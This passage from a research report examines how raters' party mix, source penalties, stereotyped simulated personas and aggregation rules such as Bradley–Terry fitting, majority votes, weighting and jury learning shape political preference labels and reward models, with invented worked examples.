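| Gap in ratings | 1.63 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Cohen's d | 2.21 | 3.63 | 2.26 | 3.76 |

The simulated gap was smaller than the real one, but Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the spread of answers, was more than 50% too large. This happened because the simulated partisans' answers varied only about half as much as real people's. Human participants in the token experiments also underestimated the diversity within each party.

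Kang and colleagues also tried giving models much more detailed personas. They had a model answer open-ended interview questions as one person, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The resulting life stories were often thousands of words long. With simple descriptions such as "I am a Republican", the gap in ratings was between 0.05 and 0.69 points, far below the real gap of 1.6. With the detailed backstories, it rose to between 0.70 and 1.32, and in most tests the full range of answers also came closer to that of real people.

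Results still depended heavily on the model. The researchers repeated a study of exaggerated meta-perceptions by Moore-Berg and her co-authors, in which the real gap on one measure was 1.18 points. With the same simple question-and-answer profile, Qwen2 gave a gap of 4.45 and Llama 3.1 gave −0.77, which is in the wrong direction. Detailed backstories changed the gaps to 2.72 and 1.01. A developer who tried only one model could therefore have concluded either that simulated partisans greatly exaggerate hostility or that they hardly notice it.

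### Current models still exaggerate

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. It gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real survey respondent, asked it to answer as that person, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. In the table, 1.0 means the simulation matched real people.

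| Model and survey | Partisan gap | Spread within each party | Share of variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, online sample | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Gemma 4, online sample | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Qwen3.8, online sample | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4, national sample | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3.8, national sample | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |

(The online survey covered five areas of policy, such as climate and taxes. The national one included abortion and sexual morality.)

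Every model exaggerated the gap between the parties and understated the differences within them. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme, with a partisan gap more than twice the real one, so a more capable model is not necessarily more accurate. But the models were not tested under quite the same conditions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have encouraged consistent party-line answers. It also ran at a low reasoning setting and only on the online survey.

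These models were answering as individual Republicans and Democrats, so differences between a party's platform and its voters can't explain the exaggeration. The exaggeration is smaller on the survey closest to this topic, the national one with questions about abortion and sexual morality. But the partisan gap in the models' answers there is still 1.4 to 1.6 times the real one, which would seriously distort a set of labels.

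Bang and colleagues also cast doubt on detailed backstories as a remedy. Many people in the online survey answered the same questions again ten days later, and most gave similar answers. Qwen3.8's personas with backstories or instructions to be diverse were only 33% to 59% as consistent. They looked less partisan mainly because their answers were more random, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers forced them to answer consistently. Kang and colleagues used different backstories and models, so this does not overturn their results, but a realistic spread of answers does not prove that the personas resemble real people.

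The researchers' own method gives each persona distinct, lasting traits, such as low interest in politics or, for a Republican, an unusually liberal view on one issue. It then adjusts the personas' answers to match real survey totals for each party. This removes the excess partisan gap, but only because the real totals supply the correct gap. A developer without Republican raters has no such totals for ratings of AI responses and would have to recruit Republicans to get them.

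### Small changes to a persona

The wording of a persona can matter as much as the model. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from real ANES respondents and asked them to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The full personas included demographics, ideology, party and past votes, plus statements such as "You love Democrats" for respondents who had given a very high rating in the survey. The personas' ratings of their own party and the other party were 15 points further apart than the real respondents' ratings.

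Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap down to the real value, but also removing the persona's party and past vote made it too small. The version that matched the real gap still failed on questions about traits. Its personas attributed good traits almost entirely to their own party and bad ones to the other until the researchers also removed the party label. The survey had no comparable questions about traits, but real partisans are unlikely to be this unanimous.

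Michailidis and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to whatever a persona mentions. A real Republican may seldom think about party while judging an answer on school vouchers, but a model told "You are a strong Republican" gets that prompt with every question. This would fit the earlier finding that naming a party changes how models code identical political statements. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, an old model, but they report similar results for newer ones, including GPT-5.4 mini.

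Two other papers point the same way. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) reports that some models gave personas more contact with their own party, and less with the other party, than ANES respondents reported. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to rating because it measured how much models endorsed political messages. Their endorsements became much more polarized when they adopted partisan personas, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques. This alone does not show exaggeration, since real partisans would also disagree about such messages.

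None of these studies had simulated partisans judge AI answers, which real partisans disagree about much less than they do about the issues themselves. A model that predicts a conservative will reject any answer that includes liberal arguments would overestimate that disagreement. Stray and colleagues released their participants' ratings, so researchers could test for this error without recruiting anyone. They could give a model each participant's profile, have it rate the same response, and compare the simulated partisan gap with the real one. The real gap for balanced answers was close to zero, so even modest stereotyping should be easy to detect.

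## How do these errors change aggregated labels and reward models?

A source penalty or a wrong guess changes one rater's label. Its effect on the finished model depends on how that label combines with thousands of others. Some errors disappear when the labels are pooled, while others can nearly triple the measured partisan gap without changing the pooled label.

### What a reward model keeps

The standard link between preference labels and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

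P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%. Adding a point to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a rater's general dislike of AI text doesn't affect comparisons.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. For a single pair of responses, the calculation is short. If a share p of the raters chose A, and m is the margin r_A − r_B, training looks for the m that minimizes:

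loss = −p·ln σ(m) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − σ(m))

The loss is smallest when σ(m) = p, so the fitted margin is m = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the pooled share. This formula doesn't depend on who chose A, so a united pool and a divided one can produce the same margin.

A developer who recorded each rater's party can check the labels for a partisan split. With anonymous labels, this may be impossible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two responses cannot identify the different types of rater. Identifying them would take rankings of three or more responses.

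### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rater pool compares two answers about gun control, and answer A sounds slightly more liberal. When nobody thinks about the source, 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans prefer A. Now suppose half of the raters in each party attribute A to the left. Among these raters, the attribution raises the log-odds of preferring A by 0.8 for Democrats and lowers them by 0.8 for Republicans.

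A share of 55% corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. Adding 0.8 gives 1.00, or about 73%. Only half the Democrats make the attribution, so the party's overall share is the average of 55% and 73%, about 64%. The same calculation lowers the Republican share from 45% to about 36%.

| Invented result | No attribution | Both parties react | Only Republicans react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats choosing A | 55% | 64% | 55% |
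| Republicans choosing A | 45% | 36% | 36% |
| Partisan gap | 10 points | 28 points | 19 points |
| Even pool: share choosing A | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Even pool: fitted margin | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Pool with 74% Democrats: share choosing A | 52.4% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Pool with 74% Democrats: fitted margin | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

When both parties react, the even pool badly exaggerates disagreement but still gives the right pooled result, so the error would not harm a reward model trained on it. But someone who sorted the raw labels by party would overestimate the disagreement and might conclude that Democrats and Republicans need separate models.

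In the pool with 74% Democrats, the imbalance alone gives A a small lead. The attribution then nearly triples the fitted margin, because three Democrats move towards A for every Republican who moves away. So an unbalanced pool and a source penalty are worse together than either is alone.

If only Republicans react, even the balanced pool turns against A, because equal and opposite errors no longer cancel theirs. The size of the shift is a guess, since no study has measured a source penalty in preference labels. The value of 0.8 matches the effect of the Freedom Party's name on Austrian coders, but they were judging what a statement meant, not whether they preferred it.

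### Which errors averaging removes

Collecting more labels reduces random error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result for m raters sampled independently from a population in which a share p prefers response A. The observed share equals p on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/m. With p at 50%, the typical error is 5 percentage points for 100 raters and half a point for 10,000. Errors from misclicks and passing moods average out in this way, provided they are as likely to favour one response as the other.

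An error that pushes many raters in the same direction does not fade. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the pooled share with a simple formula:

pooled share = p₀ + f·δ

Here p₀ is the share choosing A without the error, f is the fraction of judgments the error affects, and δ is how much it changes the probability of choosing A in those judgments. In the worked example, half the Republicans (f = 0.5) become 18 points less likely to choose A (δ = −0.18), so the party's share falls by 9 points. This shift doesn't depend on the number of raters, so a larger sample makes the developer more confident in the wrong number without correcting it.

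The raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen. Each Republican could work alone, and the errors would still add up because they point the same way. Correlation between raters causes a different problem, which is that a pool contains less information than its size suggests. For groups of n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide the number of raters by:

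1 + (n − 1)ρ

If the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, a pool of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 gives only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

Raters can agree and still share an error, as the guesses about Republicans in VOICED showed. AI judges can too. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, treats a correct label and a shared bias as two possible explanations for agreement. It notes that judges with similar training data or instructions may provide much less independent evidence than their number implies.

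Balancing a rater pool by party cancels errors only when the two parties err in opposite directions. Source penalties may partly cancel this way, but wrong guesses about other people may not. In the token experiments, Democrats and Republicans both underestimated how varied each party's opinions are. If a developer asked an evenly split pool which answer "most people" would accept, both halves could make the same mistake, and combining their labels would not remove it.

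### What a majority vote does to a close split

Some developers collect several labels for each comparison and train on the majority's choice. A vote turns a slight lean into a definite label, and the more raters there are, the more reliably it does so. Using the shares from the worked example, and assuming independent raters, the chance that the majority label is A would be:

| Pool's true share choosing A | 3 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters |
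|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% (even pool, only Republicans react) | 43% | 18% | under 1% |
| 50% (even pool, no attribution) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52.4% (74% Democrats, no attribution) | 54% | 69% | 94% |
| 56.7% (74% Democrats, both parties react) | 60% | 91% | almost 100% |

A majority vote of three raters is hardly better than asking one person. With 1,001 raters, a penalty that shifts an evenly split pool by less than 5 points is enough to make B almost certain to win. The label then looks the same as one from a pool in which 95% preferred B. Fitting a reward model to every individual label would at least preserve how close the vote was.

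Small panels also produce ties, and the rule for breaking them can affect the labels as much as the raters do. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary online workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on about half of the comparisons, so a tie-breaking rule decided the expert label for those. Depending on the rule, experts and ordinary workers favoured opposite responses in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

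Jha avoided this problem by looking at the 2,885 comparisons in which the raters within each pair agreed. Even then, the two pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both pools' labels ranked the six AI models that wrote the responses in the same order. The differences mostly cancelled out over thousands of comparisons, and the models were far enough apart that the remaining differences didn't change their order. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change rank.

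These pools differed in expertise, not politics, but a developer testing whether a pool's party mix matters could make the same mistake by checking only whether the mix changes the ranking of a few models. Reward models train on individual labels, which can differ a lot between pools even if the ranking stays the same.

### What pooled training computes

The single-pair calculation does not show how a reward model ranks many responses when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) answers this for what it calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes a rater's party and a rater's private suspicion that a liberal company wrote one of the responses.

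They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another response. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

The Borda count reflects how often a response wins but not how much each win matters to the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

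The approval scores from Stray and colleagues can illustrate what this might mean for political answers. On average, each side approved of its own argument slightly more than the balanced answer, and of the opposing argument much less. This illustration assumes that raters always choose the response their own side scored higher, which exaggerates the effect because real raters would be less uniform.

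| Response | Mean approval, even pool | Borda count, even pool | Mean approval, 74% liberal pool | Borda count, 74% liberal pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Balanced answer | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Liberal argument | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

In the even pool, the balanced answer has the highest mean approval, but all three responses tie in the comparisons. In the mostly liberal pool, the liberal argument is far ahead in the comparisons, even though its mean approval is slightly below the balanced answer's. The result misrepresents the raters because comparisons don't record how small the liberals' preference for their own argument was. This happens even though no rater in the example has a false belief or penalizes a source.

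Pooled comparisons avoid this error if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the comparisons then rank responses by average utility, the average value that raters place on each one. The condition is reasonable for minor differences in taste but fits political answers poorly, because one-sided arguments divide people much more than balanced ones do. The researchers also show that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

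The paper acknowledges that ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage. A method that gave full weight to strong feelings could serve whoever holds the most extreme views. With comparisons, a rater who hates a response counts no more than one who mildly dislikes it, which limits the damage a few furious partisans can do.

As a result, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. A liberal who wants the liberal argument to win might always vote against the balanced answer, its strongest rival, even when they like the other response less. Those labels would make the rater look more hostile to balance than they are. This is a theoretical possibility, and most raters probably know too little about the other comparisons to try it.

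### Do differences between raters reach trained models?

A change of 0.17 or 0.18 in a reward margin, as in the worked example, sounds small. The last stage of training can enlarge it. Developers usually train the language model to seek high rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, for an ideally trained model, a shift of Δr in the reward margin multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by:

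e^(Δr/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a shift of 0.18, the odds rise by about a fifth if λ is 1 and become roughly six times as high if λ is 0.1. Real training is messier than this, and a shift on one pair would hardly matter. If raters regularly mark down phrases they associate with the left, however, the reward model can learn to score those phrases lower on prompts that no rater saw.

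Siththaranjan and colleagues found direct evidence that reward models absorb differences in how people label. They used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and another on both, then tested all three with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%. The raters differed in their instructions, not their politics, but the combined model was trained without information about which standard each label followed.

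*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, comes closer to studying political differences. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender on toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. About 54% of participants leaned liberal and 19% leaned conservative, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). Without the centrists, this is the same 74-to-26 split as in the worked example.

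Conservatives rated the responses higher than liberals did for sensitivity and emotional awareness. The other three ratings, including toxicity, did not differ significantly by politics. The paper describes conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness as 27% higher, but its regression tables show that this is an odds ratio of 1.27. If 50% of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 56% of comparable conservatives would agree, a much smaller difference than 27%.

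Some responses came from a model told to answer as a Republican voter. Conservatives may have rated those responses higher because they agreed with them, and the regression has no term that would show this.

The researchers then trained seven small open models on equal numbers of ratings from each political group. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to favour preferred responses without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). The two sets of models did not differ significantly in toxicity.

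So who rates the responses affects the trained model, though only slightly in this case. Conservatives gave higher ratings, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that more lenient raters approve of more cold or careless responses, which gives the model less to learn from. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, may share liberals' idea of what emotional awareness looks like. It agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 responses, which is not enough to rule this out.

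The study also found that training on majority-vote labels reduced toxicity less than training on every rating (0.158 versus 0.242), although keeping every rating also gave the models more examples.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, found much larger effects with simulated raters. They trained two copies of the same model on political survey questions. One copy received feedback from a pool of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from a pool with the opposite mix. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. Some of these differences could come from random variation in training, but in all five runs for each type of model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic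 answers on average.

The effect also spread to topics left out of training, most clearly in the Qwen model. A rater pool's politics could therefore influence a model's answers on abortion even if the raters never saw a question about it.

In a further test with an even smaller model, the two copies disagreed on 21% of questions when the one-sided pools had 10 simulated raters per question and on 33% when they had 50. The extra raters strengthened the political lean instead of averaging it out. When both copies learned from the same general population, they disagreed on only 4% of questions. The researchers ran each of these conditions only once.

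The experiment's design adds some false polarization. Each simulated partisan preferred whichever available answer was most popular among real members of their party. If 55% of real Democrats and 45% of real Republicans favoured one of two answers, every simulated Democrat would choose it and every simulated Republican would reject it, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test and don't claim to estimate effects in commercial models. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

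### When judgments change with working conditions

All of these calculations treat a rater's preferences as fixed, but the same person may judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework for checking whether stress causes such changes in preference data. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort, and raters who share an employer and a schedule might shift together. Averaging their labels would not remove this shift, and a test set labelled by the same people would not reveal it.

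The framework proposes a method but reports no data. One of its predictions is that the more upsetting content raters see, the more they will prefer comforting responses. Only companies with records of individual raters could test this. The proposed pilot study would instead compare three versions of one open model, from different stages of training, on 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. It would measure how quickly and strongly each version comforts the user. The researchers say the pilot would test their measuring tools, not whether stressed raters caused any difference between the versions.

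The framework does not mention partisanship, but a company could use its method for studying raters to check whether labels on political prompts drift during an election campaign while labels on neutral prompts stay the same. In the election panel described earlier, the accuracy of people's meta-perceptions changed within weeks, which gives some reason to look. The company would have to rule out changes in the prompts, the instructions and the models that wrote the responses. It would also need the date of each label and the rater's party, because opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans could leave the pooled share unchanged.

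## Would different recruitment or aggregation correct the picture?

A developer who finds that a rater pool leans to one side can recruit different people or combine the existing labels differently. Either way, the developer first has to know who the raters are.

### Who is in the pools

Online workforces tend to lean Democratic when nobody sets quotas. Before setting quotas for each political group in VOICED, Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a pilot on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and two thirds of the 117 participants were Democrats. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on crowdsourced fact-checking, reports a milder imbalance among 200 workers on the same platform. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* offers a benchmark from a 2026 survey of 5,511 American adults.

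| Group | Democrat | Republican | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOICED pilot | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| *In Crowd Veritas* workers | 46% | 28% | 23% |
| VOICED after quotas | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| American adults, 2026 | 29% | 28% | 44% |

(Pew's last figure includes people who answered "something else".)

The pilot underrepresented independents even more than Republicans. But most independents lean towards a party, and Pew Research Center finds that their views are much closer to that party's than to those of independents who lean the other way. If leaners count as partisans, 47% of adults are Democrats and 43% are Republicans, which is still far from the pilot's ratio of almost three to one.

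Prolific, which supplied the participants for several studies described earlier, also leans liberal. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from commercial panels that matched the census more closely (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the Prolific sample averaged 2.83 and the panel sample 3.14. The Prolific participants were also less religious, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the panel participants.

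The researchers had chosen Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, but Prolific says the standard version sets quotas only for age, sex and ethnicity. Political balance requires a separate option, which replaces the ethnicity quota with one for party.

A pool can also change quickly. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that a blogger recommended Prolific to an audience of mostly young women in July 2021, which distorted the platform's demographics. Demographic figures that a developer collected in June would have been wrong by August.

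AI companies publish very little about their raters' politics. In 2022, OpenAI reported the gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education of 19 of the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, but not their party or ideology. No leading company appears to publish the party mix of the raters who produce its current preference labels. The political lean of the research platforms is therefore only a rough guide to that of commercial pools, which may include many specialists and people outside the United States.

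### Why public preference data can't settle the question

Two large public datasets come close to what a researcher would need. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored responses from 1 to 100, so the data show how strongly they preferred one response to another. The researchers also steered many conversations towards values and controversies, and common topics included abortion and immigration.

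But each participant wrote their own prompts. One person may have asked whether abortion is murder and another how abortion law differs between states. If the first gave lower scores, the reason could be a harder question, a worse answer or different politics. As Stray and colleagues point out, PRISM also lacks participants' positions on the issues, so researchers can't sort the scores by which side a participant is on. Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their religion, education and ethnicity and had them describe their values in their own words, but guessing a person's view of abortion from those answers would bring stereotypes back into the analysis.

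The other dataset, Community Alignment, has no political prompts. Stray's own dataset, PARETO, has shared prompts and issue positions, but it contains ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. To settle the question, a dataset would need many raters' comparisons of the same pairs of political answers, along with each rater's party and position on the issue. The comparisons would also have to come from working raters, or at least from people following the same instructions.

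### Party quotas

Quotas correct the wrong mix of parties among raters. Weerasooriya and colleagues used them to recruit almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans for VOICED.

Quotas also reduce the need for vicarious annotation, since the developer can ask Republicans directly. They don't help when the developer instructs every rater to guess what others think.

A quota sets the number of Republicans in a sample but doesn't control which Republicans take part. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) recruited about 5,000 Americans through Prolific, with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The final sample was still more educated than the population and had too few independents. Small samples make this problem worse. Prolific's political option for Americans divides a sample into 30 cells by combining five age groups, two sexes and three party categories.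 The minimum sample of 300 gives an average of ten people per cell, and Prolific warns that one participant may have to represent a whole subgroup.

Quotas can also lower the quality of answers. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covers 13,053 people, finds that samples with demographic quotas resemble the population better, even on traits outside the quotas, but their participants often answer less carefully. Two attention checks early in a study improved the answers without making the sample less representative.

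Party quotas may exaggerate the division they are meant to measure. Pew Research Center (2026) sorts Americans into nine groups by their values and finds that most people belong to a large, mixed centre, although many of them clearly favour one party. A developer who recruits "Republicans" and "Democrats" and then reports a gap between them makes the public look more like two camps than it is. Asking raters for their party just before they start work might also make their judgements more partisan.

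The second worry is easier to address than the first. Stray and colleagues set their quotas using political labels that participants had given Prolific earlier, so recruitment didn't have to remind anyone of their politics. A developer can also use party to fill the pool and then group raters differently for analysis. Refusing to record party at all seems worse, because it would leave a real split undetected.

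### Weighting to the population

Weighting keeps the same raters but changes how much each one counts. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Applied to the VOICED pilot with Pew's figures, the calculation gives:

- **Democrats:** 29 / 66 = 0.44
- **Republicans:** 28 / 23 = 1.22
- **Independents:** 44 / 11 = 4.00

The 13 or so independents would each count about nine times as much as a Democrat, so one careless independent could greatly distort the results. A standard formula for the loss of precision divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the 117 weighted raters would be only as informative as about 54 unweighted ones.

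Weighting also assumes that the people in each group who joined the pool resemble those who didn't. Verasight, a survey company, gives the example of a political survey that few less educated people answer, where those who do are unusually interested in politics. Giving them more weight to match the population makes the whole sample look even more interested. A pool's few Republicans might likewise be unusually moderate or unusually keen to argue, and weighting would give those traits more influence on the results.

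The evidence suggests that this is a serious problem. Pauketat and colleagues found that demographics, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the differences between their two samples. For moral concern about AI, the factors they measured explained only about 4% of the gap. The study covered attitudes towards AI rather than judgments of political answers, but a developer has no particular reason to expect such factors to explain more of the difference when raters judge answers about abortion.

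Weighting by age, sex and ethnicity alone would probably change political ratings very little. In a regression by Stray and colleagues, these traits had almost no detectable effect on approval once the analysis controlled for the type of answer and the participant's side of the issue. They could still matter indirectly because they correlate with which side people take, but a developer would do better to balance the sides directly.

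### Recruiting by issue position

Party quotas can still leave a pool lopsided on an issue such as the death penalty. Recruiting by position solves this directly.

A developer can't balance a single pool on 20 issues at once, but could balance the raters for each comparison instead. The developer would ask raters for their positions once, well before they start, and then assign each comparison to equal numbers of supporters and opponents on the relevant issue. Someone who supports both gun control and the death penalty would count as liberal for a prompt about guns and conservative for a prompt about the death penalty. This also weakens the objection about hardened categories, because no rater is permanently assigned to one side.

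The developer still has to decide what the positions are, and some issues have more than two. Stray and colleagues suggest proportionally representative clustering, which selects k positions from a population of n people so that any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views is represented. With 1,000 people and four positions, a like-minded group of 250 could not be left out. Positions are included because enough people hold them, whether or not the developer finds them plausible.

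This works best for familiar disputes. Users ask about new controversies every week, and a developer won't have anyone's position on those.

### Moderates and the politically disengaged

Too few moderates in a pool can exaggerate the partisan gap, even when the parties are equal in number. Suppose 70% of committed Democrats and 30% of committed Republicans prefer a certain answer, compared with 55% of less committed Democrats and 45% of less committed Republicans. If each party is half committed and half not, the real gap is 25 points. A pool of only committed partisans would show a 40-point gap, even if no rater guessed wrongly or penalized a source.

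Conservatives and people who are less engaged in politics are hard to recruit. According to a National Academies (2024) presentation, even panels built by random sampling contain too many politically engaged people and too few conservatives. Volunteer platforms are unlikely to do better. In a 2016 test, Pew Research Center found that eight of nine volunteer samples overstated how many Americans are registered to vote.

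Disengaged raters can also shrink the measured gap by answering carelessly. If every rater answers a fifth of the comparisons at random, the gap shrinks by a fifth, because random answers are distributed the same way in both parties. A developer who adds less interested people and sees the gap fall therefore needs attention checks to tell whether the pool has become more representative or just more careless.

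### What recruitment leaves untouched

None of these remedies stops raters from penalizing answers for their perceived source. A Republican who marks down an answer because it sounds like it came from a liberal company will do the same in a balanced pool. Balance helps only if Democrats' penalties happen to offset Republicans' penalties.

Recruitment can, however, determine whether anyone notices the penalty. *A political spectrograph* (2026) reports that a speaker's stated identity influenced strong Republicans in a Prolific sample. The effect did not appear in the pilot, a heavily liberal group of 296 Mechanical Turk workers and volunteers. The two groups may really have differed, as the paper suggests, or the pilot may have had too few strong Republicans to show the effect. Either way, a developer who tested for source penalties in a liberal pool could wrongly conclude there were none.

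### Keeping a separate score for each group

The simplest change in aggregation is to stop pooling liberals' and conservatives' ratings. A developer can average each side's ratings separately, or train a separate reward model on each side's labels, and then combine the two scores. Taking the mean gives the sides equal weight, however many raters each has. Taking the lower score favours answers that neither side dislikes. The rule of maximum equal approval considers only answers that no other answer beats, and picks the most evenly approved of these.

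Separate scores make a split visible, which is a large gain over a pooled label, but they don't show why the split exists. If conservatives' average is low because of a source penalty, the lower-score rule will count the penalty as a real objection and steer the model away from the answer.

Another objection to equal approval is that it can reward false balance, because an answer that gives equal space to a strong case and a weak one might please both sides more than an accurate answer would. Stray and colleagues reply that most lasting controversies are at least partly about values, and that a view with enough supporters to create a controversy is no longer fringe. They add that factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They accept some limits, such as on incitement to imminent violence.

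The reply is convincing for abortion or gun control but weaker for a question like whether vaccines cause autism, where many people believe something the evidence contradicts. A developer could avoid most of the problem by checking answers for accuracy first and applying equal approval only to those that pass. Someone would then have to judge accuracy, and partisans disagree about some facts too, but that judgment would be separate from the judgment of approval.

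### Jury learning

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed a more flexible method in *Jury Learning*. It makes the developer state openly whose judgments should count. It works in four steps:

1. The developer collects labels and keeps a record of who gave each one, along with relevant characteristics such as party.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new text.
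3. The developer specifies a jury, for example six Democrats and six Republicans. The system randomly draws raters who fit the description and predicts their labels.
4. The system combines the predicted labels into a verdict and repeats the draw many times, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual jury.

When online comment moderators and other practitioners chose juries in a test, their choices changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't show which jury is right.

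The method can correct a skewed mix of raters without discarding anyone's labels, but it can't add people who were never recruited. A jury drawn from the VOICED pilot would have to take all its Republicans from the same 27 people. With few labels from each of them, the model would also have to infer individuals' views from what it has learned about the group, which could make Republicans look more alike than they are. It would also reproduce the raters' source penalties, because it learns from their labels.

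Choosing a jury is a political decision. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a cross-section of adults, and a jury of the people most affected by a policy are all defensible choices, and they would give different verdicts. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) state the broader objection in the title of their paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*. Stray and colleagues largely agree that taking no view is impossible, because an AI model that never influenced anyone's politics would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. They defend equal approval as a way to keep the trust of both sides, which is a more modest aim than neutrality and can be tested with a survey.

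Using a majority vote also means choosing a jury, because the raters who signed up decide the result. Jury learning at least puts that choice on record, so others can object to it.

### The Community Notes method

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It infers those viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so users don't have to state their party. If two users keep disagreeing about the same notes, the system places them far apart.

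The core of the method predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The rater term i_u is high for users who rate everything generously, and the note term i_n is high for notes that people of all viewpoints rate well. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n. It is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash, so it accounts for approval that comes from political agreement. The system publishes notes whose note term exceeds a cut-off.

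An invented example shows how this differs from an average. A pool of 75 liberals and 25 conservatives rates two AI answers about gun control from 0 to 1. One answer is balanced, and both groups rate it 0.70. The other makes the liberal argument. Liberals rate it 0.90 and conservatives rate it 0.10, so its average is also 0.70. In this example, the general mean is 0.50, all rater terms are zero, and viewpoints are −1 for liberals and +1 for conservatives.

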